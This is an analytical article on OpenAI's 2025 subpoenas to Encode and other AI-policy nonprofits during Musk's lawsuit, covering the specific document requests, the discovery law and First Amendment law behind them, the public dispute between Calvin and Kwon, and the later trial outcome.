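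### The nine requests

The San Francisco Standard reported in September that OpenAI wanted documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and about contacts with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Calvin said there were none. Kwon posted the full list in October to show how limited the demands were. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine demands in *OpenAI #15*. Several refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that Kwon posted the version addressed to Calvin.

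Four of the requests dealt with ties to Musk and his possible allies:

- Request 1 covered any involvement by Musk in the formation of Encode.
- Request 2 covered any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI on Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that Musk has funded.
- Request 3 covered communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
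- Request 4 covered actual or potential donations, grants, loans or investments from Musk or his companies, whether direct or indirect.

OpenAI included Meta because it believed Musk had tried to bring Zuckerberg into the takeover bid. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told the court Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing, and that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent.

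Requests 8 and 9 were also closely related to the counterclaims. Request 8 asked about any involvement by Musk in "An Open Letter to OpenAI", a public letter about the restructuring that Encode had helped organise. Request 9 covered the February letter of intent and any other bid for OpenAI or its assets, whether or not Musk was involved, though a small policy nonprofit probably had little to hand over about a rival offer.

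The other three had no such limit. Request 5 covered all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of every contribution. OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" this, so a single spreadsheet might have been enough. Request 6 covered everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it. Read literally, it included Encode's drafts of its own amicus brief.

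Request 7 began with "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Coordination with Musk came after the word "including", so it was an example of what OpenAI wanted, not a condition. The request would have covered an email to a colleague about the bill's whistleblower clause even if nobody involved had any connection to Musk.

Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests mentions those groups. But he was working with legislators on SB 53 for an organisation that students had built, and Request 7 covered any messages he exchanged with either group about the bill. It also covered messages from former employees about the bill, and Request 6 covered their messages about the restructuring. Calvin accurately described what OpenAI would have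 received, though a reader of his thread could easily think the subpoena had singled those people out.

### Relevance, burden and private association

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the basic test for discovery. A document must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the case's needs. To judge proportionality, a court considers how important the evidence is, who else has it, what the parties can afford and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

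OpenAI had already lost on this point in an unrelated copyright case. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for evidence from a similar suit against Meta because the "broad swath of information" was out of proportion to its needs.

Rule 45 gives outsiders additional protection by requiring the lawyer who issues a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden on the recipient. Kwon defended the word "all" as standard language that lawyers expect to negotiate down. Many lawyers do work that way, but the duty applies from the moment the subpoena goes out, whether or not the recipient has hired someone who can negotiate.

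Kwon also said that an organisation which inserts itself into a lawsuit becomes subject to standard legal processes. But filing an amicus brief makes little difference to whether an organisation can be subpoenaed. It does not make the filer a party, and a company can subpoena an outsider who has filed nothing if that outsider has relevant evidence. Law360's list of filings includes an amicus brief from Delaware's attorney general in the same case. Page said, more accurately, that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided its requests were narrow and well founded.

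Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects people's freedom to organise privately around a cause. The leading case for federal courts in California is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, decided by the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in 2010. Opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage had demanded internal messages from the campaign that got voters to pass it, and the court blocked the demand.

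Under *Perry*, the group that objects must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, for instance by exposing them to harassment or making them afraid to speak frankly. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, a stricter standard than Rule 26 sets. It must also show that it has tailored the request carefully and cannot get the information elsewhere. The judges limited their ruling to private communications among the core group of people who shape a campaign's strategy and message.

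In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. A government that wants such information must tailor its demand narrowly to an important interest, and California was collecting names from every charity when it used them in only a few investigations. The case concerned a state regulation, so it applies to a private company's subpoena only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since a subpoena depends on a court's power to enforce it.

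These two decisions give a group grounds to refuse a request or to ask a judge for protection, but they do not make it unlawful to ask. Thezvi's claim that Request 2 was a First Amendment violation under them is therefore too strong.

### Musk's donations and SB 53 compared

The tests give very different answers for Request 4, on donations from Musk, and Request 7, on SB 53.

OpenAI was accusing Musk of running a campaign against it under false pretences. If he had secretly paid a nonprofit that then supported him in court, that would have been useful evidence. OpenAI had little reason to suspect this beyond the brief, but parties use discovery to find out things they don't yet know. SB 53 was a state bill that had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founders or whether Musk's bid was genuine. The only plausible connection was that Musk, who had publicly endorsed SB 1047 the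 year before, might also have been using SB 53 to attack OpenAI. That possibility would have justified a request about his involvement in SB 53, and OpenAI could have made that request by deleting the first half of Request 7.

The burdens differed just as much. To answer Request 4, Encode had to check its records for one donor and his companies, and if it found none, it could say so in a sentence. To answer Request 7, Calvin would have had to search months of emails and texts on the subject he worked on most, and a lawyer would have had to review them for privileged material. That would have been a heavy burden for such a small organisation.

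OpenAI could also have asked Musk, the opposing party, about any donations. In a later case between Musk's companies and OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered a search of his Tesla and SpaceX accounts, limited to material related to the claims and defences. The court relied partly on a July 2025 ruling from a federal court in Northern California that Musk controlled his company email accounts. OpenAI's ability to get this information from Musk makes Request 4 a little harder to justify, but a party that distrusts its opponent's answers has some reason to check them with someone else. Most of what Request 7 covered had nothing to do with Musk, so he would not have had it.

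The First Amendment adds to the difference between Requests 4 and 7. An answer to Request 4 could have exposed only Musk, who was already in the lawsuit, and people or companies acting for him. Request 7 covered Encode's private strategy on a pending bill, which is very close to what the Ninth Circuit protected in *Perry*. OpenAI was also lobbying on that bill, and people who wanted to criticise the company in confidence would have had good reason to stop writing to Calvin. His messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees might have fallen outside the core group that *Perry* covers, but Encode could still have objected that they were irrelevant and too burdensome to collect.

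A judge would probably have upheld Request 4, perhaps with tighter wording, but would almost certainly have refused Request 7 as written. Even thezvi, who harshly criticized the subpoena as a whole, did not fault OpenAI for Request 4.

The other two open-ended requests are also weak. Request 5 would have been easy to answer, but it would have revealed every donor in order to find out about one. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether its critics' backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder. The answer might interest the public, but the question is much broader than whether Musk was harassing OpenAI.

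Request 6, at least, concerned a subject central to the lawsuit. In July, Magistrate Judge Thomas S. Hixson had ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the brief firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they were relevant to Musk's claims, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). But the important evidence about OpenAI's governance was in OpenAI's own files, and Encode's opinions about that governance proved nothing.

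### The August order on the takeover bid

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "even chastised OpenAI more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. Thezvi went further and told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going well beyond questions about Encode's ties to competitors. The order they appear to be describing concerned a different matter.

In August OpenAI asked the court to make Meta produce its documents about Musk's bid. Meta objected that this was burdensome and that OpenAI should seek them from the bidders. Musk's lawyers also opposed the request, arguing that the bid was irrelevant to the current phase of the case (Reuters, *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta*, 2025).

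The magistrate judge sided with them. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further discovery by OpenAI into the $97.4 billion offer and found that questions about the offer, and any part Meta or Zuckerberg played in it, must wait. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) quotes what is probably the same order, in which a judge reconsidered discovery on the offer that month after seeing how far the discovery had spread.

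So the judge postponed one line of inquiry but did not permanently bar it. The postponement bears most directly on Request 9 and on the parts of Requests 2 and 3 about Meta's role in the bid. OpenAI had already served Encode and Calvin by then, so its requests did not defy the order. The order supports the complaint that OpenAI was pushing discovery too far, but it was not a ruling on Encode's donors or on anyone's messages about SB 53.

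### Encode's refusal

Someone who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days. The objection suspends the duty to produce the documents it covers. The side that wants them must then ask a judge to order their production, and any such order must protect someone who is not a party to the case from significant expense.

Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since." That reason answers Request 4 but not the demand for messages about SB 53. Calvin gave a broader reason in his thread, saying that OpenAI had no legal right to his private communications.

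Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests, and that the exchanges had been civil. He complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. By October he was treating the matter as over, saying, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Neither he nor Calvin mentioned a motion to compel or any ruling on the subpoenas to Encode.

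## The public dispute over OpenAI's motive, and what followed

Calvin published his account on X on 10 October 2025, eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53. He had waited so that attention would stay on the bill. He accused OpenAI of having "used the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate their critics", and of implying that Musk was behind all those critics. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had played no part in SB 53, and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to him.

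Calvin objected most to the subpoena that came to his home and sought his private messages while legislators were still debating the bill. He said someone could perhaps have defended OpenAI as acting in good faith if it had only written to Encode's corporate address to ask about the group's funders and any contact with Musk. That was generous, since a demand for every funder was already broader than the lawsuit justified.

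Calvin's argument was weaker when he brought in Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He repeated a remark from The New Yorker, in which someone who had worked with Lehane on a campaign said its goal was intimidation. The remark is some evidence of Lehane's reputation, but Calvin gave no evidence that Lehane was involved in the subpoenas.

The thread was also partly an appeal to OpenAI's staff. Calvin said he used the company's products, called its safety research "worthy of genuine praise", and wrote that many employees cared about OpenAI being a force for good. He described the episode as the most stressful period of his career. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, later told 80,000 Hours that the thread got 6 million views.

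### Kwon's defence

Jason Kwon replied the same day that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode was one of the first outside organisations to file in Musk's support. He found it odd that an AI safety group would take that side, and said that this, together with funding Encode had not fully disclosed, "raises legitimate questions about what is going on." He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said a subpoena was a routine way to find out and accused nobody, and that Encode could say so if it had no relevant information.

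Kwon denied that any of this was about SB 53 and said OpenAI's employees were free to disagree with the company about regulation, as they had been over SB 1047. When readers pointed to the demand for "all" documents on SB 53, he replied in a second post that this was standard wording. He complained that people were focusing on one word and ignoring the hundreds of others that made OpenAI's real concern clear.

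The suspicion about siding with Musk was the easiest part to answer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. It was therefore predictable that an AI safety group would oppose it in court, even without a secret backer.

It is harder to say whether the subpoena was routine, because companies in litigation often demand documents from outsiders. Page, the former litigator, made the narrower claim that nonprofits often file amicus briefs on public policy and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" for a party to subpoena them afterwards. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for twenty years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. In an exchange that thezvi reproduced, Lee called the tactics "scorched-earth", and the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was extremely hyperbolic. Neither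 Page nor Lee offered figures, and Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring. But Kwon didn't name another company that had done the same thing.

Kwon's defence of the word "all" would be more convincing if OpenAI had later narrowed the request. Calvin said the company never replied to Encode's objection, and Kwon didn't describe any offer to drop the general demand about SB 53 and keep the part about Musk. OpenAI's motive is hard to infer from its failure to pursue the matter. If it had been determined to get Calvin's messages, it would probably have gone to a judge, but it might have let the request drop either because it had sent an overbroad first draft or because it had mainly wanted to frighten him.

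Kwon also weakened his claim that the subpoena had nothing to do with SB 53. In the same post, he said OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. So OpenAI wanted information about the SB 53 campaign, or at least about who was paying for it. Wanting to know this is different from trying to stop the bill, and Kwon may have been sincere in denying that OpenAI was trying to stop it. But it is also different from looking for evidence against Musk. As Page wrote, nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

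Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure this was any better. Thezvi thought Kwon's response ruled this explanation out, because a company embarrassed by its lawyers would have apologised, and Kwon called their work routine. That goes a little too far, because Kwon's posts show that OpenAI's leadership was willing to defend the requests in October, once they had become a scandal, but not that anyone senior had read Request 7 before it went out in August.

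### Who pays for Encode

Kwon was right that Encode had not disclosed everything. Encode names seven institutional funders on its *Donate* page: the Future of Life Institute, the Archewell, Heising-Simons and We Are Family foundations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, America's Promise Alliance and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. It does not list amounts or individual donors on that page. It also has a stated policy of refusing money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, which would rule out a gift from Musk while he runs xAI.

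The Future of Life Institute is the only name on the list with a known connection to Musk. Its grant notice, *Encode* (2025), records $250,000 to Encode for general support, a large gift for an organisation with three full-time employees. The institute published the notice on 1 February 2025, five weeks after Encode filed its brief.

This gave OpenAI a better reason for suspicion than the one Kwon offered in public, and it might explain why the subpoena named the institute. But it does not contradict Calvin, because a grant from a foundation that has received Musk's money doesn't make Musk a donor to Encode unless he had some say in it, and nothing in the notice suggests that he did. OpenAI could fairly have asked whether he had, but it did not need a subpoena to learn about the grant itself, which had been public for six months.

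Encode says that ordinary staff at every frontier AI company, which would include OpenAI, have also given it money because they want their industry regulated. If any OpenAI staff had donated before August 2025, a full answer to the request about funders would have told the company which of its employees had funded one of its critics.

### The other recipients

Field reported that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October. They were Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. These subpoenas are the best available evidence on motive, because Kwon's first explanation did not cover most of them. Page checked three of the groups (Midas, Ekō and Legal Advocates) and said none had filed a brief in the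 Musk lawsuit.

The groups shared an opposition to the restructuring. Kwon wrote in his second post that several organisations, some newly formed, had run campaigns "backing his [Musk's] opposition to OpenAI's restructure". So OpenAI took agreement with Musk on this one subject as grounds to suspect that he was funding them. Page replied that all the groups on his list had publicly criticised Musk, and that believing the restructuring was bad for the public is hardly a sign of an ulterior motive.

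The Midas Project had perhaps annoyed OpenAI the most. Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee, had helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking company. He had also organised an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. On 19 August, while Johnston was travelling in California, a roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers. The man was a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organisation.

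They asked for all of the group's funders and for everything it had about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. Some of the former employees had spoken in confidence. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't funding him, and that anyone could have seen from the group's tax filing that it took in less than $75,000 the year before.

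OpenAI's grounds for suspecting some of the others of ties to Musk were thin. Months before OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the foundation's representatives had met with the company and said they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise, according to Judith Bell, its chief impact officer. OpenAI suspected that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was linked to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, The Decoder reported.

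The Tesla Place story made OpenAI look ridiculous, but it is also some evidence that people there really believed Musk was behind the opposition and were ready to treat almost anything as a clue. A company that only wanted to frighten its critics would have had little reason to investigate who owned their houses.

That belief still doesn't explain everything OpenAI requested. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for all its documents on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier, and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. Since the veto had already killed SB 1047, the request makes more sense as an attempt to learn how OpenAI's opponents worked and who was behind them. Bell reached the same conclusion about the subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation, calling it a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation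 was planning.

The pattern fits Calvin's general charge, that OpenAI was targeting its critics, better than his specific one about SB 53. Kwon posted the Midas subpoena to show that it did not mention the bill. The Future of Life Institute received its own subpoena on 2 October, three days after Newsom signed SB 53, though its president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal one in August. The restructuring came up repeatedly, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to allow it. Johnston wondered whether OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its opponents with paperwork during those weeks. The timing would have suited that purpose, but the Musk lawsuit was also approaching trial, so OpenAI's lawyers had an ordinary reason to gather evidence then.

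### What it cost to receive one

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything. But when he later tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

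James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that recipients faced heavy legal fees whether they searched their records and wrote detailed responses or asked a judge to cancel the subpoena. He thought the approach might suit a lawsuit between large companies such as X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs. He compared its conduct to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

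Grimmelmann also found it "really hard" to see how whether Musk had funded nonprofits to attack OpenAI was relevant to the lawsuit. Page was more hostile to OpenAI but had accepted that its counterclaims entitled it to ask outsiders about Musk, and his is the stronger position. The two agreed about the breadth of the demands and their effect on the recipients. Page called that effect "an effective tax on criticism" and said it would be the same whether OpenAI had meant to intimidate anyone or was only fishing for information.

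### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was saying so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the views were his own. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company had plenty of public material to fight him with and many constructive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He said OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

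Achiam compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had exposed agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company and put their equity at risk if they refused to sign. OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it. Achiam concluded that the company could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He did not say that OpenAI had set out to intimidate Calvin. He thought that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and said he meant his post as a challenge.

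Two former insiders were blunter. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former employee, was glad Calvin had spoken up and suspected almost nobody at OpenAI knew this sort of thing was happening.

If Adler was right, the staff reaction is weak evidence of why OpenAI sent the subpoenas, because those who objected had learned about them from Calvin's thread like everyone else. It does show that people who wanted OpenAI to succeed and had no sympathy for Musk found Kwon's explanation hard to accept.

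### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, less than three weeks after the thread. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake and the nonprofit stayed in control of the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Neither attorney general blocked the restructuring. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, complained of a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to keep fighting.

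In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Musk's lawsuit, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk had sought to have up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit and to have Altman and Greg Brockman removed. Toberoff said he would appeal.

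The jurors ruled only on the date, so they did not decide whether OpenAI was betraying its charitable purpose, the question that had brought Encode into the case. They also did not decide whether Musk had paid OpenAI's critics, so OpenAI's victory did not vindicate the subpoenas. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had not decided that either.

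### How Encode chose its response

In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded for 80,000 Hours a week after the verdict, Revanur said Encode had worried in August 2025 that OpenAI would get access to its texts and that conversations with legislators about SB 53 would leak. Encode had to take security precautions at the most delicate point of the negotiations, she said. She also called it "nonstandard" to subpoena both an organisation and its general counsel personally. So the subpoenas disrupted Encode's work on the bill, even though Encode handed over nothing and the bill passed.

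After Calvin's thread, Encode published a much softer statement. It said that it was reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion, that critics singled the company out disproportionately, and that OpenAI's success was critical to American dominance. According to Revanur, the statement also said that OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to. Qureshi suggested that Encode sounded intimidated and was trying to appease OpenAI.

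Revanur answered that she had wanted the public to know what had happened without making it impossible to work with the company again. Encode would run into OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill, in Sacramento, Springfield and Albany, and in Washington too. The statement did concede that OpenAI had grounds to worry about collusion, a worry Calvin had called a pretext. But it is weak evidence for Kwon's side, because Encode needed OpenAI's goodwill and so had reason to be polite.

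By May 2026 Revanur said that relations had improved "quite a bit" and that many OpenAI employees had offered Encode their support. She did not mention an apology, and neither of Kwon's posts contained one. She thought OpenAI's backing for the Illinois audit bill partly vindicated her restraint, though she didn't claim that Encode's relationship with the company had led to that backing. She gave more credit to OpenAI researchers, many of whom had only recently noticed the company's political activity and had started complaining about it to the global affairs team.
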